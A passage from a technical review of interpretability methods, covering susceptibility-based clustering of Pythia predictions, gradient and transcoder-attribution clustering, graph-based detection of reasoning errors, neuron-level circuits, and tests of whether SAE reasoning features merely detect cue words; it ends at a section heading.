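Kerce tried to group predictions by what the attention heads do while making them. Gordon and colleagues instead group predictions by which parts of the model they depend on. They make many slightly altered copies of a model, measure how the loss on each prediction changes, and cluster the predictions whose losses change in similar ways. Their main experiment used Pythia-14M, an open model with 14 million parameters, and produced 510 clusters. Some clusters follow the function of the token being predicted, but most seem to contain only predictions of a single token.

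### What a susceptibility measures

Let $x$ be a context and $y$ the token that follows it. A susceptibility describes how a component of the model, such as an attention head, would respond if the training data contained this pair slightly more often. A result from statistical physics makes it possible to find this response without retraining the model for every pair, which would be far too slow.

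Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, explain the idea with a cloud of slightly different copies of the model, in which copies that fit the data well are more common. Adding more of one pair to the data makes copies that predict this pair well more common still. If those copies also tend to share some other property, the average of that property shifts too. The size of the shift is given by a covariance, which researchers can measure without changing the data:

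$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big]$$

The weights of one copy are $w$, its loss on $y$ after $x$ is $\ell_{xy}(w)$, and its average loss over all text is $L(w)$. The property $\phi_C$ is the rise in average loss when component $C$ has altered weights and the rest of the model keeps its trained weights. The method therefore describes a head by its effect on the loss rather than by where it attends.

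In this invented example, only one head's weights vary:

| | Average loss | Prediction 1 | Prediction 2 | Prediction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Copy 1 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Copy 2 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Copy 3 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Susceptibility | | −0.025 | 0 | +0.0125 |

Damaging the head worsens prediction 1 three times as much as the average prediction, so its susceptibility is negative. Prediction 2 gets worse by exactly the average amount, so its susceptibility is zero. Prediction 3 does not depend on the head, so its susceptibility is positive.

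To get the copies, Gordon and colleagues start from the trained weights $w^*$ and take gradient descent steps with added noise, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. It draws copies with probability roughly proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta\, L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2\right)$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on a sample of the data. The first term favours a low loss and the second keeps the copy near the trained model. For Pythia-14M they set $n\beta$ to 3 and $\gamma$ to 300, and took 100 copies from each of four runs.

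Each prediction then has a vector with one susceptibility per component. The main text describes the components as attention heads, but an appendix lists 32 components for Pythia-14M, which has only 24 heads. The counts for all six models in the study are consistent with one component per head, one per MLP and two more, perhaps the embedding and unembedding matrices.

### Why similar predictions should land close together

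Gordon and colleagues argue that tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar vectors. They treat next-token probabilities as a large table and use singular value decomposition to split it into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern of contexts with a pattern of continuations.

Their small example has three equally common contexts that end in a full stop. With an even split in the third, the probabilities are:

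| Next token | Context that prefers a capital | Context that prefers a new line | Context that allows either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| New line | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first mode (singular value 0.71) captures what all three contexts have in common, that one of these two continuations comes next. The second mode (singular value 0.58) contrasts capitals with new lines, and the third context does not contribute to it.

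Any susceptibility vector is then a weighted sum:

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi$$

The coefficient $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$, which depends only on the text, multiplies how strongly $x$ shows context pattern $\alpha$ by how strongly $y$ shows continuation pattern $\beta$. The vector $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to that combination, and $\bar\chi$ is the same for every prediction. If "However" and "Therefore" start sentences in similar contexts, their coefficients are similar and their vectors should be close. In Pythia-14M, these two words share a cluster, and another cluster consists mostly of new lines after a full stop. Two predictions can also be close because the model hasn't learned the difference between them.

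Gordon and colleagues suggest that a cluster forms when its members share a strong mode $\alpha$ and the model responds strongly to it, so that $\chi_{\alpha\alpha}$ is large. But this doesn't explain how their own example separates capitals from new lines. These are the coefficients for the two typical cases:

| | $s_{11}$ | $s_{22}$ | $s_{12}$ | $s_{21}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital where a capital is expected | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
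| New line where a new line is expected | 0.71 | 0.87 | −0.71 | −0.87 |

The coefficients of $\chi_{11}$ and $\chi_{22}$ are identical, so only the mixed terms can distinguish the two cases. The table omits a third context pattern, which has a singular value of 0 and adds only mixed terms. The broader argument still holds because similar coefficients give similar vectors. But for real text, nobody knows the true probability of every continuation, so the link between clusters and modes remains a hypothesis.

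### From 780,000 predictions to 510 clusters

Gordon and colleagues took 60,000 predictions from each of 13 parts of the Pile, including code, court opinions, medical papers, emails and automatically generated maths questions. They rescaled each component to the same spread and subtracted each prediction's own mean, which removes a response common to all predictions. They then built a graph linking each prediction to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer ones.

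A good cluster in such a graph has strong links inside it and weak links to the rest. Conductance measures this:

$$\text{Cond}(S) = \frac{w(S,\bar S)}{\min(\text{vol}(S),\,\text{vol}(\bar S))}$$

The numerator is the total weight of the links between the group $S$ and everything else, $\bar S$. The volume of a group is the sum of the weights of all links at its members. A small random group scores about 1, because nearly all its links lead outside.

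To find clusters, the algorithm simulates a random walk that begins at a randomly chosen prediction and occasionally jumps back to it. It ranks the predictions by how often the walk visits them and cuts the ranking where conductance is lowest. If the cut keeps more than 99% of the ranked predictions, the walk probably began in the dense middle of the graph, and the algorithm discards that region. It also rejects groups of fewer than 20 predictions. The search ends when fewer than 0.1% of the predictions remain.

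Unlike k-means, this method leaves some predictions unclustered. The clusters have 976 members on average and together cover about 64% of the predictions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the labels, and the team reviewed them. The team also checked 30 random members from each of 12 clusters. In seven clusters, more than 90% of the members that could be judged fitted the label, and only one cluster had a rate below 75%.

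### One token in several clusters

Decimal points, full stops that end a sentence after a variable name, and full stops that end a sentence after a number each have their own cluster. A preceding digit alone can't explain why decimal points are separate from sentence-ending full stops, because the full stops in the third cluster also follow digits. The source of the text might explain it, since the decimal points come from arXiv papers and the other two clusters come mostly from maths questions.

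The dollar sign is a better test. LaTeX, a typesetting language, uses it both to open and to close a formula. The opening and closing signs fall into separate clusters even though both come from the same two sources, arXiv and Stack Exchange. Opening and closing quotation marks also fall into separate clusters.

The method can't use anything that comes after the predicted token. If a context ends in "x = 0" and the next token is a full stop, the vector is the same whether a digit or a new sentence follows. The clusters can therefore separate a token's roles, such as decimal point and end of sentence, only as far as the preceding text distinguishes them.

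### Several tokens in one cluster

The clearest grammatical example of different tokens sharing a cluster is "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. In the full list of clusters, this group also includes "is", an auxiliary verb but not a modal one. Another cluster contains 7,071 predictions of prepositions such as "to", "on" and "by".

These groupings are often incomplete. "Will" also has a cluster of its own, mostly from research proposals. The variable names h, u, y, o and w share one cluster, s and t share another, and z is in a third. The letters are interchangeable in these maths questions, so a feature that passed the substitution test would treat them all alike.

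Gordon and colleagues don't say how many clusters contain a single token, but their list of labels allows a rough count. About 300 of the 510 labels name only one predicted token, and the count is higher if we include clusters for one kind of line break or indentation. Some of these clusters may contain a few other tokens that the label leaves out. The average entropy of the tokens in a cluster is 1.23, equivalent to 3.4 equally common tokens if the unit is nats, or 2.3 if it is bits.

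A cluster with one token can still reflect a function. "And" has five clusters, and some functions belong to a single token, such as the brace that closes a block of code. But more than half of the clusters never group different words together, so they give no evidence of passing the substitution test. The same is true of the several clusters for "in" among Qwen's raw activations.

### Overlap with SAE features

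Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with SAE features from Pythia-70M, because no SAEs were available for the smaller model. They ran the text surrounding up to 30 members of each cluster through Pythia-70M. A feature matched a cluster if, for at least 80% of these members, its activation on the cluster's token was in the top tenth for that passage. 259 clusters (51%) had a match. Most matching features rarely met the activation threshold on members of other clusters.

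The rule favours features that detect words. It measures a feature's activity when the model reads a token, while the cluster describes how the model predicts that token from earlier text. A feature that was active on every "States" would match the cluster for "States" after "United", however the model predicted it. The matches fit this explanation. Of the 36 clusters listed as bigrams (fixed word pairs), 31 have a match, compared with only three of the 18 that Gordon and colleagues name as examples of more abstract patterns.

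The abstract clusters may reflect something these SAEs miss, or several SAE features may each cover part of a cluster without any reaching 80%. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate, since an SAE describes each token with several features and their method puts it in one cluster. A match can also be unspecific. One SAE feature matches five clusters, including one for "Let" in maths questions and one for "usepackage" in LaTeX files.

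### Larger models and cost

To see whether the clusters persist in larger models, the team computed susceptibilities for the same predictions in five Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The 510 original clusters had conductance well below 1 in each model's graph, so their members were still close together. But random groups are a weak baseline. Grouping predictions by token alone would probably also give low conductance, and the study doesn't report that comparison.

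Clustering the larger models from scratch gave fewer clusters:

| Parameters | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 510 | 358 | 254 | 311 | 241 | 249 |
| Components | 32 | 56 | 56 | 158 | 410 | 410 |

A larger model presumably distinguishes more patterns, so the decline probably comes from the method. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder with more weights and that distances become noisier with more components. They also suggest that larger models respond to more modes at once, which could blur the clusters.

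The compute required is another obstacle. Each run took up to five days on 16 to 40 Nvidia H200 GPUs, even though the model has only 14 million parameters. Kerce's features, by contrast, need a single forward pass per text.

### Whether the clusters reflect the model or the text

In the team's theory, the coefficients $s_{\alpha\beta}$ come entirely from the text, and the model contributes only the responses $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$. Very regular text should therefore produce clear clusters in any model that has learned it. The maths questions make up one-thirteenth of the sample but are mentioned in more than 100 of the 510 labels. Clusters that persist across the Pythia models could also reflect regularities in the text, because all of these models trained on the Pile.

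One control replaced the sampled copies with copies made by adding Gaussian noise to the weights, so that the loss no longer influenced which copies were likely. This gave 288 clusters, which were smaller and less varied, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated. The choice of copies clearly affects the clusters, but both versions use the same trained model and the same text, so the control can't show how much the model and the text each contribute.

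*Embryology of a Language Model* (Gordon et al., 2025) provides better evidence for the model's role. It tracked a model with 3 million parameters through training and found that the model's responses to patterns such as brackets were small at first and then grew quickly. The text alone can't explain that change, but a model that had learned only which words tend to follow each other might show the same growth. Comparing the 510 clusters with groups based on the previous token and the predicted token would show how much of the structure goes beyond word pairs.

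Position may also affect the vectors. *Structural Inference* (2025), which introduced the method on a model of the same size, found that the susceptibilities of several heads depended strongly on context length.

### Later work and an independent test

Members of the same group have since used susceptibilities to change models through their training data. *Patterning* reports that giving some training examples more weight can speed up or delay the formation of a structure inside a small language model. Wang, Donoway and Murfet applied the idea to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers and tends to prefer long, heavily formatted ones. They calculated how each training example affected the model's losses on a benchmark, reweighted the examples and trained again. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on questions where the answers' style was misleading, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6%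 where style pointed to the right answer.

This is good evidence that susceptibilities can predict the effects of changing the data. It doesn't test the 510 clusters, because the study measured benchmark losses instead of the responses of individual heads. The same weights also worked on Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly on Llama 3.1 8B. Wang, Donoway and Murfet take this as a sign that the weights capture something about the data and not just about one model. The same could be true of clusters that persist across the Pythia family.

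Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), an independent team, questioned the sampling in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, a study of how Pythia-1B matches brackets. With standard settings, Langevin sampling moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the copies were no longer slight variations of the trained model. When the team held the copies close enough to preserve the predictions, the loss had almost no influence on which copies the sampler drew. Such sampling would resemble the Gaussian control, which gave Gordon and colleagues worse clusters.

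Ji and colleagues estimated a different quantity, how tightly the data constrain a component's weights, and their sampling settings may differ from those used to produce the 510 clusters. It would be easy to check how far the copies of Pythia-14M moved and whether their predictions changed. Copies that move far can still be useful: in Pythia-1B, estimates from such copies tracked the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last unclosed bracket, while none of the strictly local measurements did.

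Ji and colleagues also sampled copies of the model that stayed close to the original, used them to estimate how tightly each component's weights were constrained, and compared these estimates with ablations of all 144 heads and MLPs. Components with more tightly constrained weights tended to matter more for the bracket task, with a rank correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 for brackets in natural text.

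## Clustering predictions by gradients and attributions

Susceptibilities describe a prediction by how its loss varies across many altered copies of a model. A single backward pass through the trained model takes much less compute and gives the gradient, which describes how the loss on that prediction would respond to a small change in each weight. It can also give attributions, which estimate how much each internal feature contributed to the output. Clustering gradients or attributions should group predictions that the model makes in similar ways, but in practice both also depend on which words the model predicts.

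### Clusters of gradients

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that language models learn many separate skills, and clustered gradients to find them. If two predictions rely on the same part of a model, changing the weights in that part should affect both losses similarly. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on prediction $i$, the team compared predictions by angular similarity, which is normally defined as

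$$s_{ij} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}\right)$$

The similarity between two predictions is 1 if their gradients point the same way, 0.5 if the gradients are unrelated, and 0 if they point in opposite directions. The team then used spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as links in a graph, uses the graph to give each prediction a few coordinates, and runs k-means on those coordinates.

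They used this method to sort 10,000 predictions by Pythia-70M into 400 clusters. They kept only predictions that the model gave a probability above about 90%, because it may have no mechanism for the ones it gets wrong.

One cluster holds predictions of newlines in text with a fixed line width. The model has to keep track of how full the line is, whatever words it contains, so this cluster probably reflects a computation. Another cluster holds predictions that continue numbered sequences, so it contains many different number tokens. In a second model, trained on children's stories, one cluster holds predictions of nouns that have already appeared in the story, such as "door" and "wagon".

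Most clusters, however, contain predictions of a single token, as the susceptibility clusters do. Michaud and colleagues found that the predictions in a cluster usually also share a reason. They left out predictions that the model could make by copying a repeated three-token sequence. Such predictions are very common and were hard to group in early experiments. Copying is one of the clearest examples of the same computation applied to different words, so the difficulty of grouping these predictions means the method comes close to failing the substitution test.

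The form of the gradient helps to explain why. For a weight matrix with input $a$, the gradient at one position is $\delta a^\top$, where $\delta$ is the error signal that comes back from the output. The dot product of two such gradients is

$$(\delta_i \cdot \delta_j)(a_i \cdot a_j)$$

Two predictions therefore have similar gradients only if both their inputs and their error signals are similar. If the inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.9 but the error signals only 0.1, the gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.09. That is an angular similarity of 0.53, barely above the 0.5 of unrelated gradients. The error signal starts from the difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual next token, so it depends on that token. Michaud and colleagues excluded the gradients of the embedding and unembedding matrices to reduce the influence of the words, but the error signal still carries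 the token's identity into every other layer.

Michaud and colleagues also tested the method on an artificial task with 500 known subtasks, each of which requires checking whether three particular bits add up to an odd number. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average than gradients from different subtasks, so the method can detect a shared computation when each input requires only one. They consider it unrealistic to assume this of ordinary text, where several skills may contribute to one prediction.

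### Transcoders and attributions

A gradient over millions of weights is hard to interpret. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, instead describe outputs by the features of a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates an MLP. For an MLP input $x$, a transcoder computes

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = \sum_f h_f d_f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

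Each feature $f$ adds a fixed direction $d_f$, scaled by its strength $h_f$, to the output. Training minimises the difference between $\text{TC}(x)$ and the real MLP's output while keeping most strengths at zero. As with an SAE, the training does not favour features that ignore words.

To estimate how much feature $j$ contributed to a token $y$, Cho and colleagues multiply its strength by a gradient:

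$$A_{j\to y} = h_j\,\frac{\partial \tilde\ell_y}{\partial h_j}, \qquad \tilde\ell_y = \ell_y - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\ell_v$$

Here $\ell_y$ is the token's logit and $V$ is the vocabulary. Subtracting the mean logit removes changes that raise every logit equally, which don't affect the probabilities. For example, if a feature has a strength of 2 and each extra unit of strength raises the centred logit by 0.3, its attribution is 0.6. This is a linear estimate, so it can be wrong if removing the feature would change how later layers respond.

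The method compares different answers to the same prompt. For each answer, Cho and colleagues average the attributions over all the answer's tokens, counting only features at positions in the prompt. This gives one number for each combination of position, layer and feature.

The model computes the prompt's features before it starts to answer, so their strengths are the same for every answer. Only the gradients differ, and these depend on the words in the answer. A different "mechanism" therefore means that different prompt features support the answer's tokens, and some of that difference may come from word choice.

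### Clustering answers by meaning and mechanism

Cho and colleagues sampled 500 different answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions from Qwen3-8B, with at most 20 tokens per answer. They gave each answer $n$ two descriptions. The vector $e_n$ comes from a separate text-embedding model and represents the answer's meaning, and $a_n$ contains the attributions. The clustering minimises

$$H(C) + \gamma\beta\sum_n w_n\|e_n-\mu^{(e)}_{c(n)}\|_2^2 + (1-\gamma)\beta\sum_n w_n\|a_n-\mu^{(a)}_{c(n)}\|_1$$

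Here $c(n)$ is the cluster containing answer $n$, the $\mu$ are that cluster's two centres, and $w_n$ gives more likely answers more weight. The entropy $H(C)$ is a penalty that grows as the answers spread over more clusters. A larger $\beta$ favours more clusters, and $\gamma$ shifts the emphasis from mechanism to meaning.

The algorithm starts with a single cluster, then splits or removes clusters whenever doing so lowers the total. For example, evenly splitting a cluster that holds half of the weight raises the entropy by $0.5\ln 2 \approx 0.35$, so the algorithm makes the split only if the two distance terms together fall by more than that.

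Across the settings tested, this gave a lower combined distance than k-means on either description alone in 94% of comparisons with a similar entropy. These are the results for $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$:

| Method | Entropy | Distance in meaning | Distance in attributions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint clustering | 1.87 | 0.18 | 9.15 | 4.66 |
| K-means on meaning | 1.83 | 0.13 | 42.07 | 21.10 |
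| K-means on attributions | 1.83 | 0.18 | 29.48 | 14.83 |

The k-means rows support the idea that meaning and mechanism differ, since clusters with similar meanings have widely scattered attributions. The advantage of joint clustering is less convincing, because only the joint method minimises the distances in the table. Joint clustering and k-means on attributions both score 0.18 for meaning, so joint clustering does better only on attributions, even though they are all that k-means used. This is probably because k-means minimises squared distances, while the table sums absolute ones. Clustering the attributions alone with absolute distances would be a fairer baseline.

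The two descriptions also have very different scales. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the nominally balanced setting, attributions account for 98% of the combined distance, so the method mostly clusters mechanisms. Even with $\gamma = 0.9$, attributions account for 89%. In Gemma-3-4B, k-means on attributions beat the joint method in four of nine settings.

Candidate steps with similar meanings can have different attributions, as in a maths problem that asks for the radius of a sphere whose volume and surface area are numerically equal. After Qwen3-0.6B had written six steps, Cho and colleagues sampled candidates for the seventh. Two candidates simplify the equation to $r/3 = 1$ and conclude that $r = 3$. The researchers clustered the candidates six times, each time using a different earlier step as the source of the attributions. The two candidates shared a cluster for the first step but not for any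 of the other five.

The two texts mean almost the same thing, so the attributions probably separated them, but we can't be certain because the clustering also uses meaning. One text writes the fraction as $\frac{r}{3}$ and the other as $\frac{1}{3}r$, and only one adds "units". Different attributions could reflect these small differences in wording rather than different ways of solving the equation.

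The clusters for a question about who sang a song also suggest that wording matters. With three clusters, one held answers that named a solo artist and bolded the song title, and another held similar answers without bolding. The third held answers that named and described bands. Qwen3-8B invented many singers, and their names varied widely within each cluster. The clusters therefore don't depend on the specific name, but they follow formatting and sentence style more than how the model tried to recall the singer.

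### Steering the clusters

To test the clusters by intervention, the team picked a representative answer from each cluster and took the five or ten prompt features with the largest attributions. They then strengthened the features with positive attributions and weakened those with negative ones, or did the reverse, and measured the scores of the cluster's answers.

A small change of this kind should raise the representative answer's score almost by definition, because the attributions come from the gradient of that score. An effect on the other answers would be more informative. In Qwen3-8B, the rank correlation between the strength of the intervention and the change in score was between 0.20 and 0.35. With features from a random member of the same cluster, it was between 0.10 and 0.22. With clusters based only on meaning, it stayed close to zero, which is good evidence that answers with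 similar meanings don't necessarily depend on the same features.

The results vary a lot between models and tasks. The correlations were much higher in Qwen3-4B, from 0.68 to 0.84, when the team used features with both positive and negative attributions. In that model, a random member worked about as well as the representative, because answers in a cluster shared 93% of their top five features. But on multiple-choice exam questions with Qwen3-8B, the correlations were close to zero, and the intervention that should have lowered the cluster's scores the most raised them by 4 to 5 points on average.

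The reported scores also cover only the cluster that the team was trying to promote. Many answers to a question start the same way, so a feature could raise all their scores. Reporting the score changes for the other clusters would show whether the features are specific to one cluster.

### Predicting errors from the shape of a graph

Attributions between features can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each feature to the later features and output tokens it influences. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2025) used the shape of such graphs to predict whether a step in a model's written reasoning was correct. Its measures don't record which features or words are in the graph, so they resemble Kerce's invariant features, but they come from a much larger model.

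The team replaced every MLP in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder and built a graph for each reasoning step. They kept the parts that accounted for most of the influence on the output, typically 80%, and calculated three groups of measures:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Whole graph | Number of active features, probability of the output token, entropy of the output |
| Features | Mean, maximum and spread of strengths and influence, number of active features per layer |
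| Connections | Density of links, how central individual features are, how well the graph is connected |

A classifier then learned to distinguish correct from incorrect steps in Boolean logic, arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in words. These are the AUROC scores:

| Training data | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
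| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Best other method | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

When trained and tested on the same task, the classifier beat every other method in the comparison, including probes on the model's activations. It would still be a poor error detector in practice, because catching 95% of the errors would also mean flagging 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in GSM8K.

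The classifier transferred poorly between tasks. Training on Boolean logic helped somewhat with arithmetic, but both transfers between Boolean logic and GSM8K scored below chance, so a pattern that indicated an error in one task was weak evidence of a correct step in the other. Removing the words from a description evidently doesn't make it independent of the task. Training on all three tasks worked fairly well, but a classifier can achieve this by learning a separate pattern for each task.

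The measures of the graph's connections mattered least. In arithmetic, removing them lowered the score from 0.925 to 0.909, compared with 0.896 without the whole-graph measures and 0.883 without the feature measures. The whole-graph measures include the probability and entropy of the output, which don't describe the graph's shape. Zhao and colleagues don't report a classifier that uses only the connection measures, so we don't know how much shape alone can predict.

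The classifier might also recognise difficult steps rather than errors. If the model often gets multiplication wrong, for instance, the classifier could flag a graph typical of multiplication even when the answer is right. The classifier outperformed other methods on arithmetic problems with 5, 7 and 10 operators, so problem length probably does not explain its advantage. Comparing correct and incorrect steps that involve the same operation would be a stricter test.

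Zhao and colleagues also corrected a few errors by intervention. In one case, the model had to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied 7 by 14 too early. When the team set a highly active feature associated with multiplication to zero, the model added 14 and 7 first and got the right answer. This shows that the feature contributed to that error. But the fix depended on knowing what the feature represented, which the structural measures don't include.

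### Circuits traced in neurons

All of these attributions depend on the transcoder, which only approximates the MLP. Zhao and colleagues analysed a model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so some of the patterns they found could come from the replacement. This is less of a problem for Cho and colleagues' steering experiments, which kept the original MLPs and added only the changes to the chosen features, but their clusters still rely on the transcoder's features.

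*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the MLP's own neurons instead of learned features. These neurons are the individual numbers the MLP computes after its nonlinear function and before its final matrix. Researchers had often assumed that neurons were too entangled to give small, readable circuits.

The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The team ranked neurons by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced all other neurons with their average values on 40 new pairs. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

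$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here $m$ is the average score of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, and "nothing" means every neuron is set to its average value. About 200 neurons were enough to reach a faithfulness close to 1, and replacing only those neurons removed nearly all of the preference for the right verb. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller for the same faithfulness.

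An older attribution method needed more neurons than SAE features to reach the same result. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activation by a gradient from a version of the model with its nonlinear parts held fixed. This version also holds the attention weights fixed, so the resulting circuits don't explain why a head attends to one position instead of another.

These results weaken the case for accepting a transcoder's errors to get a readable circuit. But Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs, not transcoders, and subject-verb agreement is a simple task.

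Using neurons doesn't remove word-level features either. The team asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons with high attributions. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". An earlier study of a different model had found the same groups with transcoders. The "Texas" and "say Austin" groups would fail the substitution test, as would a direction for "the answer is Mary". To produce the word "Austin", a model needs something specific to that word, whichever method researchers use to describe it.

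The "say a capital" group is more promising. Changing the strength of one of its neurons switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions about different cities. This neuron therefore passes the intervention test across different cities and states. However, its automatic description is narrower and refers to the word "is" in text about state capitals. All 50 questions used the same style, so rewording them would show whether the neuron depends on that phrasing.

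Cho and colleagues could cluster the answers again using neuron attributions to test whether the clusters depend on the transcoder. If answers with bold titles still separated from those without, the transcoder would be an unlikely cause of the separation. The team could also find out how much the wording contributes by comparing pairs of answers that differ only in formatting with pairs that name different singers in the same format.

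## Testing whether sparse autoencoder features follow reasoning or single words

Several research groups have used SAEs to look for reasoning features. They typically run a model on texts that reason step by step and on ordinary texts, then pick the features that are much more active on the reasoning texts. But the reasoning texts contain many words like "wait", "therefore" and "let's", so this method would also pick a feature that only detects such words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features picked this way in six open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Most of the features responded to a few inserted words, and none of the others the team examined met all its criteria for a reasoning feature.

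### Criteria for a reasoning feature

Ma and colleagues count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

1. It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
2. It stays inactive on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning.
3. It stays active when someone paraphrases the reasoning without changing its logic.

Stability under paraphrase is a form of the substitution test, and ignoring the typical phrases is a form of the context test. The criteria don't include an intervention test. Ma and colleagues consider steering poor evidence that a feature follows reasoning, because strengthening a feature that represents only the word "wait" could still make a model write "wait" more often and so change what it writes next.

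### Why sparsity can favour a cue word

To explain why SAEs might prefer words, the team analyses a simple model of an activation on reasoning text:

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a cue that appears in most reasoning texts, such as "wait". The random vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the order of the steps. It has an average squared length of 1 and spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The SAE has one feature for each of the $k$ directions, so it could represent $h$ perfectly if training did not penalise active features.

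With a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$, the best code moves every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and drops any that are smaller than that. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, a cue of strength 1 keeps 0.9 of its strength. The varied part has just as much total energy (squared length) when $b = 1$, but most of its coordinates may fall below the cut-off of 0.1. The theorem limits how much of this energy the code recovers on average:

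$$\text{recovered energy} \le b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, this gives:

| Dimensions of the varied part | Typical size of a coordinate | Bound on recovered energy | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 900 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

The last column uses an exact formula from the proof and shows that the loss is even larger than the bound implies. SAEs that keep only the $K$ strongest features have a similar problem. With $K = 10$, they recover on average at most 19% of the varied energy when that energy covers 900 dimensions, and at most 2% when it covers 10,000.

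However, sparsity favours any stable direction, not only one for a word. If a model had one direction for "drawing a conclusion", an SAE would keep it as easily as the cue. The analysis assumes no such direction exists, because it treats the cue as the only thing that all reasoning texts share. A real SAE also has many more features than directions and could learn one for each common pattern of reasoning. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train.

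### Inserting words into ordinary text

The reasoning texts in their main experiments came from two collections, one of hard maths problems and one of general questions, and the ordinary texts came from the Pile. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source and cut each to 64 tokens. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by how much higher this maximum was for reasoning texts than for ordinary ones, measured as Cohen's $d$, and kept the top 100 as candidates.

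For each candidate feature, the team found the tokens and short sequences that activated it most strongly in the reasoning texts. The team inserted these into 500 ordinary texts in eight ways, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text or replacing random words with them. It compared the feature's highest activation on these texts with its highest activation on unaltered ones.

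The study covers 22 combinations of model, layer, text collection and ranking method. In the 14 main combinations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded to the insertions, compared with 43% to 96% in the other eight.

These counts include effects as small as $d = 0.2$. If activations followed a normal distribution, a $d$ of 0.2 would mean that a random altered text scored higher than a random unaltered one only 56% of the time, compared with 71% for a $d$ of 0.8. Stricter thresholds give lower shares in the main configurations:

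| Smallest effect counted | Share of all 1,400 candidates | Range across configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 74% | 45–90% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 29–75% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 23–66% |

So large effects are common but not typical. In the two Gemma-2 models, which are not among the main configurations, only 1% to 8% of candidates showed a large effect.

Ma and colleagues also classified each feature by the strongest of its eight effects. With 500 texts in each group, chance would rarely produce a $d$ of 0.2, so this choice probably caused few false positives. But it makes the test easy to fail, since a feature counts as word-driven even if it responds weakly to one kind of insertion and not at all to the other seven.

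Using the highest activation at any position is a bigger problem. A feature that is active only on an inserted "wait" gets a high score even if the rest of the text has no effect on it. Choosing candidates by the same measure also favours features with a sharp peak on one word over those that are moderately active throughout a passage, so the method may have missed the features most likely to track reasoning. Cutting the texts to 64 tokens could make this worse. If these are the opening tokens, they may do little more than restate the problem and announce a plan.

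The size of the response is also hard to judge from averages. In one configuration of Gemma-3-12B, the insertions raised the candidates' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning texts. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning texts, so a few very strong responses may explain why the means are so close.

### Searching for counterexamples

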